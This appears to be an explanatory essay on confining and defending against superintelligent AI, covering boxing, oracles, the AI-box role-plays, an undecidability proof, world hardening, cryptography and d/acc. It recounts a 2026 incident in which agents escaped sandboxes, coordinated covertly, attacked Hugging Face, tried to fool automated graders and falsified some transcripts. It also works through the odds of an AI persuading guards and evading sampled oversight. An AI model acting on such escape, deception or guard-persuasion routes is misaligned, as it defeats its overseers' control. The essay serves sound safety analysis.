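Bostrom's 2014 book lists four methods of capability control. Boxing cuts the AI off from the world, either physically or by restricting the information that goes in and out. In the extreme case, the machine has no network connection and sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Stunting means running the AI on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. Tripwires shut the AI down automatically if it shows signs of becoming too dangerous. Incentive methods do not limit its abilities but make it depend on a reward that people control, so that it risks losing the reward if it misbehaves.

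A stunted AI may be too weak to be worth building, and its makers have to judge in advance how weak it must be to be safe. A tripwire detects only the signs its designers thought of, and it doesn't help if the staff see the alarm and switch the AI back on anyway. According to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which reviews Bostrom's methods, a superintelligence offered incentives may not trust people to deliver the promised reward, or may worry that its operator won't notice when the reward has been earned. In either case, it would do better to take control of the reward, which the incentives were meant to prevent.

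That leaves boxing as the main proposal, with tripwires as a second layer in case the box leaks.

### Answering questions and nothing else

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that developers keep advanced AIs in simulated worlds until they understood how the AIs behaved. But as Fox (2024) recounts in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Chalmers also saw that a complete seal would have to keep out all information about the real world, and that an AI without this information could not help with any real problem. Every practical design therefore leaves some channel open. Limiting an AI's ability to affect the world makes it safer but also less useful.

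The best-known compromise is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design in *Thinking inside the box* and found considerable difficulties even in this narrow use. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summary, the paper covers topics including physical security, the oracle's ability to manipulate the people it talks to, and which questions are safe to ask. They expect an oracle to be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

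One way to make an oracle safer is to restrict how much information it can send. An oracle that may only reply yes or no sends one bit per question, so *k* replies can carry at most 2^*k* different messages. Twenty replies allow about a million, while a page of ordinary prose allows far more. This restriction limits how precisely the AI can steer its reader, but not how much depends on each reply. If a government asks whether a new vaccine is safe for everyone and acts on the answer, a single false reply could cause a catastrophe.

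So the danger depends largely on whether people can check an answer before they act on it. A mathematical proof is close to the ideal case, because people can verify it with a short, simple program and need not trust its author. A design for a factory or a plan for ending a war is very hard to check, and those are the answers people would most want from a superintelligence. If people carry out a plan they do not understand, the oracle is acting on the world through them, which its confinement was meant to prevent.

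Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. This would catch a single lying oracle, but not oracles that share a hidden goal because their makers trained them in similar ways, if each could work out which lie the others would tell. An oracle might also have its own reasons to escape, such as getting more computing power or controlling which questions people ask it.

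Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had concluded in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a guard who spends one minute reading a reply gives the AI almost two years to prepare the next one. The argument works if the guard has to outthink the prisoner, but it is much weaker if the guard accepts only proofs, because more time to think does not make a false theorem provable.

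Even effective confinement protects people only as long as the AI's owner maintains it. If a rival sells an AI with access to email, bank accounts and factories, a company will be tempted to gradually give its own AI the same access. This can happen without the AI outwitting anyone. Other developers may never confine their AIs. These two weaknesses would justify Sotala and Yampolskiy's choice to leave confinement out of their long-term proposals, even if the engineering were flawless.

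### The AI-box role-plays

According to Barten, much of the pessimism about confining an AI in a "box" comes from a few role-playing games. In 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of games in which he played a boxed AI and another person played the "gatekeeper", who could let it out. They communicated only by text chat. According to Fox, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games, and a second experimenter, Corwin, reported similar results on a larger scale.

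Five games are a small sample. If each had been an independent trial with the same chance of escape, three escapes in five would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky has also kept the conversations private, so nobody else can tell whether he used an argument that might work on a trained guard or one that worked only because both players knew it was a game. The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would get out whatever they decided, which presumably made it easier to give in.

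The games could also understate the danger, because a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Their defenders need to claim only that if a person can sometimes persuade a guard to release them through a text channel, a better persuader probably can too. It is therefore a bad design to let one guard chat freely with the AI and decide alone whether to release it. Laboratories could instead require several people to agree, or give the power of release to people who never speak to the AI. If an AI had a 60% chance of persuading each of three guards and the chances were independent, it would persuade all three about 22% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an argument that convinces one guard is likely to convince another.

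### A proof about checking programs

Alfonseca and colleagues argue in an article published in 2021 that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, even with infallible guards, because of limits on what any computer can calculate.

They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose a program could always predict the answer. A programmer could then write a second program that applies this predictor to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about the second program, so no such predictor can exist.

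The argument then goes from halting to harm:

1. Suppose somebody has written *Harm*, a program that takes any program *R* with any input *D* and always determines correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. *HaltHarm* harms people if and only if *T* stops.
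4. Applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would therefore reveal whether *T* stops on *I*, whatever *T* and *I* are.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every case, so *Harm* cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take harmful actions. A guard would then have to judge every possible program, which no guard can do.

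The theorem is correct, but weaker than the article's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence "containable" only if some strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. The requirement to allow all other actions makes the task impossible. The proof does not rule out a safeguard that blocks every program it cannot verify, which would never let a harmful one through. Such a safeguard would also block many harmless programs, perhaps including nearly all the useful ones. The theorem is therefore best understood as a precise version of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and does not establish how bad that trade-off is for any particular system.

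The proof does not depend on intelligence either. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including a phone. Phones run untrusted code every day in sandboxes, which restrict what the code can reach without predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are confident, for all practical purposes, that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, even though nobody can prove it. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. They also think that the methods engineers use to prove certain restricted programs safe, for instance in train scheduling, are no use for a machine that takes in information about the whole world and works on problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about current methods and ambitious uses, and the theorem does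 not support it.

One of their own examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in a particular case. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about forty programs for a very simple machine with five internal states had resisted all analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-verified proof. Still, it took decades to analyse programs that each fit on a single line, which gives little reason to hope that anyone could verify a superintelligence.

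Fox replies instead by changing the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues define it by what a program outputs, but Fox also requires that the program leak no dangerous information while it runs, for example by writing a secret into its memory and then erasing it. Containment then depends partly on how a program computes its results. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, but the theorem does not cover properties that depend on how they compute it. Fox concludes that it is an open question whether this stricter form of containment can be decided, and thinks proofs may be possible for certain systems and properties, such as people's ability to switch a machine off.

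This does not help defenders much. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable under the simpler definition and suspects that it is also undecidable under the stricter one. Fox cites the AI-box role-plays in support, but role-plays are strange evidence for a mathematical claim. A simpler and better reply is that defenders need only one container that holds one AI, not a method that works for every program.

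### The escapes of 2026

In 2026 some AI agents escaped the sandboxes their developers had put them in. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which OpenAI described in a technical report that August. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It ran many copies of them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and it switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. It also connected the agents to an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed. Agents used this shared service to leave messages for each other, and later to get out of the sandboxes.

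| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin to leave notes for one another in the package service. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the cybersecurity test and advise that the run need not stop. |
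| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of the service. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and start to add protections. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents with the attack. |
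| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had obtained, and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. By then, nine days had passed since the first break-in and more than three weeks since the alert of 27 June. The agents had taken under 13 hours to go from a single foothold to administrative control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, and they also downloaded four private code repositories.

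The tripwires set off alarms twice before the attack, but the people who responded misjudged what they saw. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise in early July that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. It also admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The chance of catching the AI after a failed attempt, *d* in the earlier formula, was low here even though the defenders owned the building, the computers and the logs.

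Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and assigned work to others. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, though at least one declined.

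Some of the test's tasks were impossible by accident, and agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It believes the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, trying to do well on a test was enough to produce a mass escape, so a developer cannot leave an AI unconfined just because the AI is not hostile to people and has no ambition to take over.

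The case is weak evidence against boxing in general. OpenAI's sandbox was a working environment, far less isolated than a Faraday cage, and the agents escaped through a shared service that made it useful. A stricter container might have held them, but it would have been less convenient, which OpenAI had not wanted to accept. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of protection for its research systems, on the assumption that any single one may fail. It also ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and found that attempts to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own preliminary experiments, run after the escape, and they concern its finished products. The escape happened in research, where the newest and least understood models run with the fewest safeguards.

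The outcome gives little reason for optimism either. People did regain control, and OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. But these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. An AI that was planning a takeover would have a strong reason to avoid detection, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. A breach may also make it harder to confine the next AI. On 19 July, after the attack had ended, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

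The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. One commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

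The Hugging Face attack was the largest of many incidents. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes ordinary cheating as well as escapes, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many runs it covers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. If the next agents to escape are better at avoiding notice, people may first learn of an escape from its effects on the outside world.

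## Hardening the world against attack

World hardening means securing the power stations, laboratories and weapons that an attacking AI would need. Unlike a sandbox, which protects people only from the AI inside it, hardening applies no matter who built the AI or how it got loose. In a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the hopeful case for this approach. They suggest that even a superintelligence has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can use those limits to build safeguards it would struggle to overcome. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim to have shown it.

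### Limits that bind any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to treat an ASI as they treat any other attacker, and they borrow four terms from computer security. *Primitives* are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher or a Faraday cage. *Protocols* set out how the primitives work together, such as who holds which key. *Practices* add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, because staff will find a way round a rule that makes their jobs impossible. The *threat model* is a list of what the attacker can do, and people who call an ASI unstoppable have usually assumed that it can do anything.

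Proving that a defence works requires assuming that there is at least one specific thing the attacker cannot do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this the security assumption. For a cipher, it might be that nobody can factor large numbers quickly, and for an operating system, it might be that nobody can tamper with a core of trusted code. According to the paper, it is unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents.

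Physics sets some limits on what a superintelligence could do, but most are far beyond human abilities. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people and can copy themselves. The speed of light would limit such a mind, but that does not help defenders protect a reservoir.

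Computational complexity, the study of how fast a problem gets harder as it grows, looks more promising. But *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that its theorems mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through any thousand towns, but delivery firms routinely find good routes. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate advantage in results. Both are good arguments against the hope that complexity will keep AI weak, but they are weaker arguments against relying on ciphers, because a cipher's designer can choose hard cases.

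These limits also apply to defenders. Alfonseca and colleagues used them to argue that containment is impossible, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result about guardrails, which are programs that sit between an AI and a computer and decide what may run. It also shows that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program. RAND's hypothesis is consistent with both results because it requires only that the attacker cannot solve some problems, and it allows a guardrail that blocks far more than necessary.

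### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a story in which Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's abilities grow in steps, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a control at each step.

| Control | What AIvan can no longer do | What AIvan can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Copy the keys from a hacked computer | Pick up radio signals that the equipment leaks |
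| Faraday shielding | Pick up those signals from outside | Attack the cipher |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Use a quantum computer against older ciphers | Find new mathematics that breaks the newer ones |
| One-time pad made from true randomness | Break the cipher by any calculation | Attack everything around the cipher |

The third control currently looks the least reliable. Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on a secret over a line that others can overhear, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) emphasizes that it depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard to reverse. A large quantum computer would break most of the versions now in use, and the replacements have a poor record. SIKE passed early tests at NIST, the American standards body, before researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour's work on an ordinary PC. McEliece had withstood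 attack for nearly fifty years, but in August 2026 researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it. Preliminary estimates put the computation required below NIST's security threshold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has also found new attacks on a post-quantum candidate and on a simplified version of a standard cipher.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now and any mathematical problem that survives attack by AI will deserve more trust. He is right if some problems survive. If none do, people would probably still have symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, because there are so many ways to scramble a message that a single trick is unlikely to break them all. However, they would have to exchange keys in person.

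A one-time pad removes the doubt about mathematics. It is a list of random letters, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Alice numbers the letters from A as 0 to Z as 25, then adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of her message, starting again at A after Z. With the pad QDLWHO, her message ATTACK becomes QWEWJY. Bob subtracts the pad to recover ATTACK.

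AIvan intercepts QWEWJY. The pad NSZSWV would turn those letters into DEFEND, and some other pad would turn them into any six-letter message one cares to name. There are 26⁶ possible pads, about 309 million, and AIvan could try them all in a moment. It would finish with a list of every possible six-letter message and no reason to prefer one. More generally, for any message *m* of *n* letters and any intercepted text *c*, exactly one pad links the two. If the pad is truly random, then

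P(*c* | *m*) = 1/26^*n* for every *m*, and so P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

If AIvan thought an attack was 90% likely before it saw the text, it should still think so afterwards. The text contains no information about which message Alice chose, so no amount of intelligence can extract any.

The proof assumes that the pad is random, secret and never reused, and any of these assumptions can fail. *A Survey of Entropy Failure as an Attack Surface* (Carlson, Carlson and Mumm, 2026) treats poor randomness as a target in its own right. If a computer stretches a short random seed into a long pad, AIvan only has to guess the seed. If Alice uses a pad twice, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between two messages in ordinary language. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum post by someone who hopes to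 run a superintelligence under such encryption, acknowledges that one-time pads failed during the Second World War despite the proof.

Even with the pad, AIvan can see when Alice writes to Bob and how long each message is. If it correctly guesses that a message is ATTACK, it can add the difference between ATTACK and DEFEND to the encrypted text, and Bob will receive DEFEND. AIvan doesn't need to know the pad to do this. Alice can prevent it with an authentication code, which uses up more shared key. Somebody still has to carry the pad to Bob and keep it safe. New physics would not help AIvan break the encryption mathematically, but it might let AIvan read the pad through the wall of the shielded room.

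Mathematics helps most with secrecy. A hospital needs its electricity to stay on, and encryption can't stop an attacker from cutting the cable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each control makes AIvan use more time, energy or computing power and makes people more likely to notice it. The story supports that claim for messages, but power grids and pathogens need a separate argument because they have no equivalent of the one-time pad.

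### Guards and targets

The attacker's obvious way around these defenses is to persuade people to help it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning routes that bypass the protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that every attempt risks exposure. They also suggest that no one person should be able to give the attacker what it wants. For example, a secret-sharing scheme can divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person knows one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two leave every height possible, so two traitors learn nothing about the key, however clever the attacker helping them is.

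If an AI had an independent 30% chance of winning over each holder, it would still win over three or more of the five about 16% of the time. Requiring all five shares would cut this to about 0.2%, but losing a single share would then destroy the key.

Barten thinks the work on persuasion is the best part of RAND's report, but he is scathing about the rest because the safeguards it names have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a machine from any network. Faraday cages and cryptography don't help if someone can talk a member of staff into bypassing them. Limits on bandwidth may not help if the AI needs to send only a little data. Most of these failures come from how people use the safeguards rather than from the science behind them, but this still supports Barten's criticism because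 an attacker will target whatever is weakest.

The history of cryptography also supports his complaint that RAND's repeated security reviews would be too slow. According to AI Frontiers, NIST estimates that new encryption algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use once they were available.

Barten's most serious objection is that there are too many things to protect. He proposes a simple threat model in which an AI kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten the rest into submission. It could use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food and water, cause accidents at nuclear power plants, or hack self-driving cars. Much of the equipment involved is online, and Barten doubts that anyone could surround all of it with layers of trustworthy people.

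Suppose that four guards protect each target and that the AI has a 0.3 chance of persuading any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that all four yield is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. But if the AI tries 500 such targets, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^500, or about 0.98.

On these assumptions, nine guards at each target would bring the figure down to about 1% at little expense, since 4,500 guards would be only a small army. But this assumes that guards fail independently, and they may share the same training, employer and fear for their families. Suppose that at one target in ten the AI finds an approach that works on each guard with probability 0.9, and that its chance elsewhere is about 0.23, which keeps the average at 0.3.

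| How guards fail | Guards per target | Chance that a given target falls | Average number lost out of 500 | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 0.8% | 4 | 98% |
| Independently | 9 | 0.002% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Shared weakness at one target in ten | 4 | 6.8% | 34 | almost 100% |
| Shared weakness at one target in ten | 9 | 3.9% | 19 | almost 100% |
| One chance in ten of a weakness shared by all targets | 9 | 3.9% | 19 | 10% |

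When guards share a weakness, adding five more cuts the losses by less than half. If the weakness is the same at every target, there is a good chance that the AI takes no targets, but if it finds the weakness, it takes about 190 at once. Defenders would therefore do better to make the guards different from one another than to hire more of them. One might answer to a machine that demands a physical key, another to a foreign government, and a third might never receive messages from outside.

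The 98% also assumes that the AI gets to try all 500 targets. At a target with four independent guards, there is a 99% chance that at least one refuses, and that guard can raise the alarm. If people took the first report seriously, an AI that approached the targets one at a time would probably not get far, but one with thousands of copies could approach them all on the same afternoon. People may also misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's staff did with both alerts they had before the attack on Hugging Face.

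### When one domain is enough

Layers of defence multiply the protection along a single route of attack, as the guards do, but a defender has to block every route. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" holds that if attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, the whole defence fails however strong it is elsewhere. Their candidates for such a domain include hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and inventing new technology.

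The theorem is close to a tautology, because "sufficient for takeover" already assumes the conclusion. The important question is whether any one domain is sufficient. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, convinces someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. That takes hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, so layered defences would have several chances to interrupt it. They also suggest a lethal and contagious pathogen, which is a more convincing example of a sufficient domain.

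The theorem helps in deciding where to spend money. If five routes to takeover each have a 95% chance of staying closed, and the chances are independent, all five stay closed about 77% of the time. If one of them has only a 50% chance, the chance that all five stay closed cannot exceed 50%, even if the other four are perfect. Barten and Martin estimate that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They are unsure about propaganda and think physical defence depends on the context. They call these ratings speculative, but biology and computer security are the sensible places to look for progress.

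### Software that nobody can break into

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. The best-known success is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose Australian developers completed the main proof in 2009. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, the 30 million or more lines of the Linux kernel would take about 70,000 person-years. AI could speed this up, since the models that have begun to settle open problems in mathematics may also be able to write such proofs. People could check the proofs without trusting the AI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) goes further and calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI".

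A proof covers only what is in the specification. *Provably safe systems* cites one article about a backdoor hidden in a tiny part of a computer chip and another about hackers who work out passwords from the sound of typing. Either attack could succeed even if the program itself had no flaws.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann for the nonprofit Foresight Institute, argues that the larger problem is adoption, because computer scientists have known most of what secure systems require since the 1960s and 1970s. Its main example is capability-based security. On an ordinary computer, a text editor can usually open any file that its user can. In a capability system, it can open only the file that the user hands to it, so an attacker who hijacks the editor can steal little. But the world has built an economy worth trillions of dollars on the older design, and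 starting again would cost too much.

Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows inside the old one and gradually replaces it, much as personal computers grew up beside mainframes. Building codes that require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes during renovation work in a similar way. Peterson and colleagues list several promising projects, including running Linux inside seL4 and CHERI, a design for more secure processors, but found that none had been widely adopted. They expect that after a major breach, frightened organisations would make matters worse by spending even more on familiar methods that do not work, because those count as best practice.

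More recent authors disagree about whether attackers or defenders are winning. The American Security Project, a US think tank, believes that infrastructure defenders can gain and keep the advantage in cyberspace if they act now. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns in Small Wars Journal (2026) of a coming "vulnerability tsunami". Both could be right about different defenders. A cloud company can use AI to find and repair its own flaws within days. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* raises more concern about volunteers who maintain free software, small businesses, and the old control systems of water and electricity utilities. By the single-domain argument, the utilities' control systems matter most.

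### Biological defences

Barten and Martin's list of defenses in biology is better surveillance for new pathogens, faster vaccine design, factories spread over many places, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening acts earliest, because companies that make DNA can refuse to supply the parts of a dangerous organism. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and other researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team and the software's makers then issued a patch, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. An attacker that can produce thousands of variants would look for the other 3%.

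Cleaning the air may be a better defence against an inventive attacker. Filters trap particles without anyone having to identify them first, so they work on a pathogen nobody has seen before. But they do nothing about poisoned food, and they protect only the buildings that have them.

Barten and Martin doubt that AI risk researchers have much to add in any of these fields, which already have their own experts and budgets. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that society invests too little in such robustness because everyone shares the benefits but only those who invest bear the costs. These views are compatible. Employers pay plenty of people to work on computer security and vaccines, but to deal with threats like theft and influenza, and hardly anyone has a commercial reason to prepare a water company for a superintelligence.

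### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposes building protective technologies first. His 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, named this approach "d/acc", which Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that he wants technology to advance, but wants the kinds that protect people to advance faster than the kinds that help to harm them. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI when you*, interviewed him about four categories of defence: large-scale physical protection, such as fortifications and the Starlink satellite network; protection against disease, such as vaccine platforms and cleaner air; cybersecurity; and defences against misinformation.

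One advantage of the programme over treaties is that people can start without anyone's agreement. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, advertised a start-up programme for listeners who wanted to build defensive technologies. It offered founders twelve weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. But keeping a whole civilisation to the plan is hard. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that a culture of defensive building would last until 2200 if people had incentives to build something else.

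Buterin does not claim that d/acc alone would stop a superintelligence, which his 2023 essay discusses in a separate section. In the 2024 interview he argued against slowing AI down. But by January 2025 he was warning that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and, as Bitcoinist reports, that accelerating good technology would not be enough. According to Coinlive's summary, he also proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a worldwide mechanism for a "soft pause" in industrial-scale hardware. The best-known advocate of defensive technology thus came to want a way to slow AI down as well, which fits Seth Herd's view that these defences suit AGI better than ASI.

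### Many watchers instead of one ruler

Peterson and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They expect knowledge of how to build one to spread quickly even if the first is perfectly confined. Once AGIs are loose, only the rules that other systems enforce will limit them, and those rules are no stronger than the computers that enforce them. They therefore put secure software first, arguing that the world must be safe against hackers before it can be safe against AGI.

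They distrust any plan that gives one government or one machine control. They see civilisation as already a superintelligence, far more intelligent than any individual and made up of people and machines that mostly deal with each other voluntarily. They would add AGIs to this arrangement and strengthen its rules. Against weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, which they thought was decades away, they support an "active shield", a network of automatic systems that watch for attacks and watch one another. The network would show people only information that met criteria agreed in advance, and all countries would switch it on together.

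This appealing picture assumes that no single AI, or group of cooperating AIs, becomes stronger than everyone else combined. If civilisation as a whole is the defender, it also has to notice the attacker and respond in time, which is difficult because civilisation reacts slowly. The active shield also fits poorly with the rest of the programme. Peterson and colleagues say it would have an effective monopoly of force, so an AI that captured it would have taken over in one step.

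### Restricting what an AI can get away with

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* gives a more cautious account. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith separates controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. Option control includes limiting what the AI can do, securing the laboratory that runs it, and hardening the wider world. Some of this hardening is static, like prison bars, and some is oversight, like guards.

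On his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best way of behaving well. Let *P* be the chance that a rogue attempt succeeds, and let *W*, *F* and *C* be the values the AI places on success, on failure and on cooperation. It then goes rogue if

*P* × *W* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *C*

With *W* at 100, *F* at 0 and *C* at 20, an attack is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 20%. Defences that reduce that chance from 30% to 15% would therefore deter it. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks hardening can be worthwhile against a superintelligence even if it leaves some routes of attack open. Hardening does much less to deter an AI that gains almost nothing from cooperating.

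He thinks the central difficulty is that a superintelligence could use strategies that people would never have thought of, and so could not block in advance, or that people would not recognise as dangerous while they were under way. Even an overseer who could recognise every bad action might be too slow or too expensive to use on every action. If a laboratory checks a random tenth of an AI's actions, and the AI needs only five bad ones, there is a 59% chance that all five go unchecked.

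Carlsmith concludes that robust hardening against superintelligence will probably require superhuman help to find weak points beforehand and to spot an attack in progress. He therefore thinks option control is most promising for earlier systems, and that building full superintelligences will probably also require a mature science of controlling motivations. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to overpower humanity, given its defences, but able enough to improve those defences enormously. Developers would have to be careful about which AIs they used, because an AI secretly working against them could leave a few holes in the systems it was supposed to repair.

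## Using aligned AI against hostile AI

If people need superhuman help to find the holes in their defences, other AIs are the obvious source. The proposed strategy is for a majority of powerful AIs, all intent-aligned, to find and defeat the few that are not. They might repair software before a hostile AI could exploit it, trace stolen money and computing power, design vaccines against new pathogens, and warn people whom an AI was trying to manipulate. Yudkowsky described a friendly majority of this kind in 2008. The strategy avoids the objection that a superintelligence outclasses every human defender, because the defenders would include AIs.

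### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a well-known short version of this argument in a TIME interview in January 2024. When the journalist Billy Perrigo asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI, LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, much as police and armies do. According to TIME, he considers the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous". He was offering a reason not to worry, and he did not describe how anyone would build the defence.

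Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI models. LeCun answered that American police keep their legal monopoly although many people own extremely powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said those weapons were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. That comparison doesn't answer the objection. American police can cope with armed citizens because no citizen has more firepower than the state, but the worry about superintelligence is that somebody's AI could overpower the state.

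Carlsmith proposes a more demanding programme, "AI for AI safety". He argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. Guarding against hostile AIs is one use for that labour. Unlike LeCun, Carlsmith thinks that somebody has to organise this work and that it could fail.

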